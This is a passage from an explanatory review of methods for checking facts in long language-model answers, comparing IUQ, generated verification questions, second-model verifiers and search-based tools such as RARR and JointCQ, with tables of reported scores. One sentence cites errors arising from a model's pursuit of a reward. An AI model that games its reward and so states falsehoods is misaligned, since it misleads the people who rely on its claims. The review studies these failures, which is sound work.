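Fan and colleagues assume that a false claim makes later claims less reliable, since the model writes them to fit. They add up the unfaithfulness of each claim and those before it, with less weight for claims further back:

W(cᵢ) = Σ (1 − F(cⱼ)) e^(−λ(i − j)), for j from 1 to i

The constant λ controls how quickly the influence of earlier claims fades. If λ is 1, the previous claim counts for 37 percent of its weight and the one before that for 14 percent. The first claim about Byrne has a W of 0.83. The second has a faithfulness of 0.40, so its W is 0.60 + 0.37 × 0.83, or about 0.91.

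The final score multiplies W by S, the share of the five versions that support the claim:

U(cᵢ) = S(cᵢ) × W(cᵢ)

The paper calls U an uncertainty score, but the formula can't measure uncertainty sensibly because greater support raises U. With λ set to 1, the claim that Byrne was an Irish architect scores 0.60 × 0.83 = 0.50. The claim that he founded Baxter Byrne Associates appears in only one version and has a W of 0.98, so it scores 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.20. The second claim has less support and more unfaithfulness, yet its uncertainty score is less than half that of the first. U can't measure confidence either, because unfaithfulness also raises it.

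In discussing the Byrne example, Fan and colleagues say that low faithfulness reduces the weight of a claim's support. That would fit a confidence score that multiplies support by faithfulness, but they don't give such a formula. Their released code is a better basis for reproducing their results than this equation.

### What IUQ's extra questions achieve

The tests covered six models and two sets of subjects: 50 people from FActScore and 50 topics from LongFact, a collection of requests for detailed answers in fields such as science and history. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models, except that the average for the most uncertain token leaves out GPT-4o.

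| Method | FActScore | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |
| Network of claims and versions | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Share of versions that support the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Token probabilities of the answers to the questions | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Most uncertain token in the claim | 0.638 | 0.543 |

The network method, like SeSE, links claims to the versions that support them. It gives higher scores to claims that are close to everything else in the network. IUQ beats the best alternative by 0.023 on FActScore and 0.017 on LongFact. Given 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect claim, it would rank about two more pairs in the right order.

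With GPT-4o, IUQ had no advantage on the biographies, scoring 0.748 against 0.749 for the network. GPT-4o also had the highest average faithfulness there, 0.93, compared with 0.68 to 0.82 for the four other models with published figures. IUQ has less to detect when a model produces fewer invented stories, so the gain may be smaller still for the much stronger models of 2026.

Most of the gain comes from asking about each claim separately. In a test on four of the models, counting supporting versions averaged 0.825 on FActScore. Adding each claim's own faithfulness raised this to 0.849, and carrying unfaithfulness forward from earlier claims raised it to 0.856.

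To test whether earlier claims matter more than later ones, the researchers compared the answers with claims that came later in the text. This version averaged 0.846 on FActScore, better than counting supporting versions but worse than the full method. They take the drop as confirmation that models invent details to fit what they have already written. But the full method compares the answers with the claim itself as well as the earlier claims, and the drop could be due entirely to the reversed version leaving that claim out.

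For GPT-4o alone, the experiment involved 9,035 claims, 20,387 questions and 61,161 answers. On average, each claim needed about 2.3 questions and 6.8 answers, plus a judgment of how much the answers contradicted the text.

Fan and colleagues report that IUQ uses 47.3 percent more tokens than the network method. Both totals include 99,586 tokens per subject for labeling claims as correct or incorrect, which is necessary only in an experiment. Without the labeling, IUQ uses about 254,000 tokens per subject, 81 percent more than the network method's 140,000 or so. With 90 claims per subject, as with GPT-4o, that is about 2,800 tokens per claim for IUQ and 1,550 for the network method. Judging contradictions accounts for nearly two-thirds of the extra tokens.

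That is a lot of extra computation for two more correct orderings in a hundred. It may be worthwhile for texts about obscure people, where a model is more likely to build a whole story on a false premise. For well-known subjects, counting supporting versions gives nearly the same result using a little over half the tokens.

### Rewriting the text or asking directly

Results are worse when a program relies on the questions alone. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of checks on texts by five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The texts were biographies and answers to a new set of 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

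The table shows the AUROC of each method's best variant, averaged over the five models. The call counts come from the paper's formulas for a text with 25 claims, assuming either ten new versions of the text or one question per claim with six answers.

| Method | Extra model calls | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from new versions | 11 | 0.768 | 0.687 |
| Network of claims and versions | 31 | 0.773 | 0.685 |
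| Generated questions | 176 | 0.635 | 0.572 |

Asking the questions took 16 times as many language model calls as counting support and gave much worse results. Asking the model to state its confidence in each claim also worked better than the questions. The call counts exclude the small entailment model that compares texts, which needs much less compute than a large language model.

Bouchard and colleagues blame the small size of the claims. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she was also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one right answer, but the question contains it. The full sentence lists all five professions, so it allows a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" When the program wrote questions about whole sentences, it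 scored 0.670 on biographies, close to the 0.687 for counting the versions that supported each sentence.

Another likely cause is that their program compares the answers only with one another, so a claim looks safe even if every answer contradicts it in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues had included the original claim in the comparison to prevent this.

These differences may explain why Zhao and colleagues got much better results from generated questions, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.85. They included the claim, as Farquhar and colleagues had, and averaged over several questions. The poor results in the newer comparison therefore apply to a reduced version of the method with one question per claim, which was still the most expensive of the three in the table.

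Having the model write more versions of the text with the extra tokens IUQ uses for its questions would probably achieve little. IUQ already uses five new versions, and in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, accuracy barely improved after five.

The check that takes the least compute is to ask the model once whether the claim is true. Qin and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B on claims from LongFact, using Google Search to label them. The table gives balanced accuracy.

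| Method | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a probability that the claim is true | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT with 20 new texts | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| Ask "true or false" | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Ask "true or false", with reasoning first | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Train the model on labeled claims | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Train it on claims, explanations and questions | 79.6% | 80.9% |

Asking one true-or-false question worked as well as generating 20 new texts, and letting the model reason first seems to have helped further. The LongFact test set had only about 270 claims, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. Asking the model for a probability worked badly because it was overconfident about false claims.

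The method in the last row uses generated questions to train the model. The researchers turned each training claim into a question and trained the model to give the correct answer with an explanation. Adding these questions raised accuracy on LongFact from 77.5 to 79.6 percent. After training, the model judges each claim directly, so the questions add no computation when it checks a text.

Neither the ConFactCheck paper nor the IUQ paper reports a score for asking a single true-or-false question. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that this worked better than generating a question and comparing answers. Without the same test on newer models, it is unclear whether either method improves on the true-or-false question, which takes the least computation.

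### Errors in the labels

All of these comparisons depend on labels that mark each claim or answer as correct or incorrect, and a language model produced most of those labels. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on measuring uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used automatic labels, and only 14 of those 61 compared the labels with human judgments.

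If the labeling errors have nothing to do with the scores under test, they pull every AUROC toward 0.5:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here a is the share of claims labeled correct that really are correct, and b is the share labeled incorrect that really are incorrect. If both are 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.864 appears as 0.791, and one of 0.841 appears as 0.773. The gap shrinks from 0.023 to 0.018, but the better method stays ahead.

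Ilia and Aziz labeled short answers from four models by hand and ranked seven measures of uncertainty, first using the human labels and then using labels from various automatic judges. Even judges with similar accuracy produced different rankings, because the rankings also depended on which answers were mislabeled. A labeling error distorts the ranking more when the uncertainty measure had correctly assigned low uncertainty to that answer.

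Automatic labels lowered the AUROC of the best measures most. With human labels, asking Llama 3.1 8B to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.92 on trivia questions, the highest of the seven measures. Its AUROC averaged 0.81 with the more accurate automatic judges and 0.70 with mediocre ones. Over all 12 combinations of models and questions, the more accurate judges lowered the best measure's AUROC by an average of about 0.04, which is larger than IUQ's lead on either set of subjects. That lead may still be real, because the same labels apply to every method in the comparison, but a lead that small could depend on which claims the labeling model got wrong.

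GPT-4o labeled all the claims in the IUQ tests by comparing them with passages from Wikipedia, and it was also one of the six models whose claims IUQ checked. Fan and colleagues do not report comparing its labels with human ones. Gupta and colleagues compared their own automatic labels with human ones on 150 answers from each question set. The automatic labels matched an individual person's 83 to 93 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88 to 96 percent of the time.

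Some disagreements between ConFactCheck and the labels arise because a label covers only part of the answer. One HotpotQA question asked which White House office building was once the State, War, and Navy Building. The model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dated from 1952, though it was built between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the date. Because the label covered only the building's name, the test counted this correct flag as a false alarm.

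Ilia and Aziz found that about 100 hand-labeled answers per test were enough to tell good automatic judges from bad ones. They recommend using such a sample to check whether automatic and human labels produce the same ranking of the methods, since a judge can agree with people on most answers and still get the ranking wrong.

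## When a model gives the same wrong answer again

Suppose a model learned in training that Ana Ruiz founded the Lisbon clinic in 1931, but the right year is 1934. The question "When did Ana Ruiz found the Lisbon clinic?" has only one correct answer and doesn't hint at the wrong year. The model still answers "1931" because that is the year it learned. Asking better questions, hiding the draft from the model and sampling repeatedly help with errors that vary between attempts, but not with this one.

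### What a match or a mismatch justifies

| | The new answer is the same | The new answer is different |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | The program rightly keeps the claim. | False alarm. Replacing the claim would add an error. |
| **The claim is false** | The program keeps the error, and asking again won't expose it. | The program catches the error. The new answer may also be wrong, so this justifies a warning but not a replacement. |

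The program can check whether the model's answers match, but not whether the claim is true, so the value of a match as evidence depends on how often the model repeats its errors.

Suppose 30 of 100 claims are false, and the model gives the same answer again for 63 of the 70 true ones. The table uses invented rates to show what happens as the model repeats more of its errors.

| Share of errors repeated | Errors caught | True claims flagged | Share of kept claims that are true |
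|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 63 / 66 = 95% |
| 40% | 18 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 63 / 75 = 84% |
| 80% | 6 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 63 / 87 = 72% |

Without any check, 70 percent of the claims would be true. In the last row, the check barely improves on that, and more than half of its warnings are false alarms.

If the model repeats a share r of its errors, comparing its answers can catch at most a share 1 − r of them. AUROC has a similar limit. Suppose the check gives repeated errors the same scores as true claims and gives all other errors lower scores. It then ranks a true claim above a repeated error only half the time, so its AUROC is 1 − r/2, or 0.80 when r is 40 percent.

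Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit for semantic entropy, which they say "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". They attribute such errors to false training data (such as common misconceptions), a model's pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Their tests counted all these errors against the method, so they regard their scores as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations.

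They also argue that confabulations are a main source of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a classifier that can also detect other kinds of error. This evidence is indirect, since the classifier may have done worse for other reasons.

### How training can reinforce an error

A model can also learn false statements from its own writing. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct final answers. The reward makes the whole text more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the statement, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest".

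They trained six small open models on two sets of questions, one from TriviaQA and one about the stories and articles in a collection called QuALITY. They collected and tested the false statements as follows:

1. For each training question, they picked a random response that had the right final answer.
2. GPT-4.1-mini looked for a false statement in the reasoning. It checked TriviaQA statements by web search and QuALITY statements against the source text.
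3. It turned the false statement into a multiple-choice question, with that statement as one option and three others that it made up.
4. The researchers put the question to versions of the model saved before and after the training step that rewarded the response.

One researcher checked 200 of the TriviaQA statements by hand and found that 98 percent were false. For comparison, the researchers also collected false statements from responses to questions not used in training. The table shows how often, on average, the six models chose their own false statement.

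| Source of the false statement | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after | QuALITY, before | QuALITY, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded responses | 40.4% | 44.4% | 73.5% | 79.2% |
| Responses that received no reward | 42.1% | 42.0% | 79.8% | 80.2% |

The reward raised the rate by an average of 4.8 points. The rate rose little or not at all for false statements from responses with wrong final answers, which also suggests that the reward caused the rise. Retracting a false statement made no significant difference. The rise was largest for hard questions, which the models rarely answered correctly.

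The high starting rates are less alarming than they look, because the true answer was usually not among the options. It was an option in only 39 of the 200 TriviaQA questions the researchers inspected, and in none of the QuALITY questions. On those 39 questions, which come closest to a real check, the models chose the true answer 27 times before training and 15 times after, and chose the false statement 8 times before and 14 times after.

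When "None of the above" was an option, the models chose it 7.2 points less often after the reward. A checking program therefore gets fewer useful warnings, because an answer that doesn't confirm a claim is a sign that the claim may be wrong.

Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that chooses a false option wouldn't necessarily write the same falsehood unprompted. They did find that the rewarded statements became more probable as text, which is closer to ordinary writing. But they didn't ask open questions of the kind a checking program uses, so the study doesn't show how many more errors a model would repeat when asked again. It does suggest that this kind of training makes the problem worse by making some errors more stable.

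### Asking another model

A model with different training may not have learned the same error. In *LM vs LM*, a second model could ask the questions, but the model that made the claim still answered them. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a second model answer the questions.

Some repeated errors depend on the wording of the question, and others depend on the model. When asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", ChatGPT repeatedly said no and gave false divisors. When asked "Is the number 3691 prime?", it correctly said yes. Rewording a question can expose an error that depends on the wording, without a second model.

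Their method, SAC³, works like this:

1. A model rewords the original question ten times and discards any version that has changed in meaning.
2. The model under test answers each new version.
3. A second model, the verifier, answers the original question and the new versions.
4. A model judges whether each new question and answer, taken together, mean the same as the original pair.

The last step has to include the questions, because "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "no" to "Does 3691 have any other factors?" The final score is:

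Z = Z_Q + λ(Z_M + Z_QM)

Z_Q is the share of the tested model's answers to the reworded questions that disagree with its original answer. Z_M and Z_QM are the same measure for the verifier's answers to the original question and the reworded questions, respectively. A higher Z means the original answer is more suspicious, and λ sets how much weight the verifier's answers get.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting GPT-3.5's wrong answers. The two verifiers, Falcon 7B and Guanaco 33B, were small open models from 2023.

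| What the program compares with the original answer | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten new answers to the same question | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| GPT-3.5's answers to reworded questions | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Falcon's answers | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| Guanaco's answers | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| GPT-3.5's reworded answers and Guanaco's answers | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Rewording the questions helped on both sets. Using Guanaco's answers worked better than rewording on HotpotQA but worse on Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Guanaco having more knowledge than GPT-3.5 about the HotpotQA questions but not about the Natural Questions ones. Each set had only 250 answers, so differences of two or three hundredths could be chance.

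SAC³'s most striking results, AUROCs above 0.99 for rewording, come from two artificial tests. In one, on whether numbers are prime, every number was prime, so a model that always answered yes would have looked like an excellent checker. In the other, about US senators and the colleges they attended, the verifiers refused to answer many questions. When all the original answers were false, Guanaco's answers caught only 45.6 percent of them.

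*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reports that existing methods that check only one model's answers already perform close to as well as such methods can. It proposes adding a second model and taking a weighted average of how much the first model's answers disagree with each other and how much they disagree with the second model's.

Using a second model to answer the questions doesn't always help. When Gupta and colleagues had Llama and Qwen answer ConFactCheck's questions about each other's drafts, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.01 to 0.03 in three of four comparisons and rose by 0.01 in the other. Both models were small, and neither may have known much that the other didn't.

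### How far models share their errors

The gain from a second model depends on how often it makes the same mistake as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
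|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but only by about 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This complicates the choice of a verifier, because a stronger one makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are more likely to match those of another strong model.

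In the worked example where the first model repeats 40 percent of its errors, it repeats 12. Suppose a second model gets half of those 12 questions wrong, and 60 percent of its wrong answers match the first model's. It will repeat about 4 of the errors and expose the other 8. Open questions allow many more wrong answers than multiple choice, which should make accidental matches rarer. But errors a model repeats when asked again may well come from common misconceptions, which a second model could have learned too.

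The overlap can be much larger in a specialized field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

Yet at least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A program that flagged every disagreement among the 15 would therefore miss very few errors. It would also flag many correct answers, since one mistaken model is enough to cause a disagreement, and the disagreement alone wouldn't show which answer was correct.

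### Using the question as a search query

Search provides information without relying on any model's memory. A generated question resembles what a person would type into a search engine, so a program can use it as the query.

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) did this in *RARR*, before Chain-of-Verification appeared. In their example, a draft says a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. One question the model writes is how often the nostrils switch. A Google search finds an article that puts the average at about two hours, and the model changes the draft to match.

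For each question, the program retrieves five web pages, divides them into passages of four sentences and keeps the passage that seems most relevant. A language model then works out the answers implied by the draft and by the passage, much as Q² does. If the two disagree, the model edits the draft. The program rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half of the text, because the model sometimes rewrites the draft to resemble the passage.

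RARR therefore uses the question both to find evidence and to specify which detail the model should compare. Gao and colleagues avoid calling this fact-checking, because a source that supports a claim may be wrong.

### JointCQ

In *JointCQ*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a question and a chatbot's answer, list the claims in the answer and write a search query for each, all in one response. Google returns ten short extracts per query. A second model, Qwen3-14B, reads each claim with its extracts and labels the claim correct, hallucinated or unverifiable.

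This verifier compares the claim with the evidence, as in the entailment methods described earlier. The question is only used to find that evidence. The verifier does not receive the query and has no expected answer to match.

Xu and colleagues set three criteria for a good query. It should be relevant to the claim, it should be concise, and it should use natural language that works in Google Search. They give an example of each:

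| Criterion | Claim | Accepted query | Rejected query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Mozart's father was Johann Strauss II. | Who is Mozart's father? | Who is Johann Strauss II's father? |
| Conciseness | Vines and grapes stand for the link between Christ and the Eucharist, and for growth and abundance. | What is the symbolism of vines and grapes in Christianity? | A long question that names all of these meanings |
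| Usability | Comte held that reason is a tool for understanding knowledge, not a source of it. | A plain question about how Comte saw reason's part in gaining knowledge | A string of keywords, such as "reason knowledge source" |

All three accepted queries leave out the detail being checked, but none of the criteria requires that. "Was Johann Strauss II Mozart's father?" is relevant, short and natural, even though it contains the error.

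The claims had to be supported by the question and answer, cover every checkable fact in the answer, and each make sense alone. To create training data, four models answered 4,000 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Qwen3-32B wrote claims and queries from the answers, then judged them against the criteria. Only 61.8 percent of claims passed the test of making sense alone, while at least 98 percent of queries passed the tests of conciseness and usability. The high rates for queries may be partly due to the model grading its own work. The researchers kept 2,000 examples and used 1,800 of them to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B.

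They tested the method on 1,000 answers from the ANAH collection and 206 from HalluQA, a Chinese collection. The table shows the percentage of whole answers that each method classified correctly. FacTool and HaluAgent are earlier systems that also use search.

| Method | ANAH, English | ANAH, Chinese | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 71.8 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 70.2 | 67.6 | 56.3 |
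| FacTool | 74.2 | 68.6 | 56.8 |
| HaluAgent | 72.8 | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| JointCQ | 75.8 | 72.6 | 80.6 |

JointCQ beat SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers sampled from the same model, by 5 to 6 points on ANAH and by 24 on HalluQA. This gap would be expected if many of the same errors recurred across samples, but the methods also differ in other ways. JointCQ's 1.6-point lead over FacTool in English could be due to chance, since each half of ANAH has 500 answers.

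Further tests on ANAH changed one part of the method at a time. The figures are for single sentences and exclude any that the version being tested could not verify.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.9 | 74.2 |
| No filtering of the training data | 77.4 | 72.3 |
| Search for the claim itself, without a query | 76.6 | 70.2 |
| Untrained Qwen3-32B writes claims and queries separately | 76.0 | 71.0 |

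Searching with a written question was better than searching with the claim itself, by 2.3 points of accuracy and 4 points of F1. The trained model also did better than the untrained model that wrote its training data, which was more than twice its size. Filtering the data made a smaller difference, which could be due to chance.

### Combining retrieval with self-checking

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes CoVe-RAG+, which adds document retrieval to Chain-of-Verification. The program retrieves documents, such as engineering standards, and the model drafts an answer from them. The model then writes a question about each claim in the draft and answers it from the same documents. If the model's confidence in an answer is low, the program retrieves more documents and the model tries again.

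The paper reports FActScores of 55.9 for Chain-of-Verification, 60.8 for retrieval alone and 71.4 for the combination, all on engineering tasks. Dhuliawala and colleagues had reported the same three scores for Llama 65B's biographies, with 55.9 for the drafts, 60.8 for the joint version and 71.4 for factor+revise. Three matches on a different task are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the figures are not good evidence that the combination works.

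The design can also miss errors caused by an outdated standard. If the standard leads the model to write a wrong value in the draft, the same standard will confirm that value during the check. The model may then be confident, so the program won't look for another document. The paper lists outdated standards and ambiguous queries among the causes of the remaining errors.

### Errors that search adds

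Web pages can repeat an error just as a model can. If one popular page wrongly gives 1931 as the year Ana Ruiz founded the clinic and other sites copy it, ten search results may all repeat the same mistake. The model may have learned the wrong year from those same pages, in which case its memory and the search results will agree.

A badly written query makes this more likely. "Ana Ruiz Lisbon clinic 1931" favors pages that contain 1931, whereas "When did Ana Ruiz found the Lisbon clinic?" does not favor them over pages that contain 1934. An answerer reading a fixed source may reject a question that inherits a false year, but a search engine may find a page with the same mistake. Xu and colleagues do not measure how often this happens.

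Search can also introduce errors into a correct draft. RARR keeps only one passage per question and edits the draft to agree with it, so if that passage is wrong, RARR can replace a correct year with a wrong one.

The method can also misjudge a claim when the search doesn't find the needed information. JointCQ instructs the verifier to label a claim hallucinated if the extracts are relevant but don't support it. A correct founding date for Ruiz's clinic would get that label if the ten extracts discussed the clinic but didn't give the date. If the extracts are irrelevant, the verifier labels the claim unverifiable. The main tests count unverifiable claims as free of error, so an obscure false claim can pass when the search finds nothing about it.
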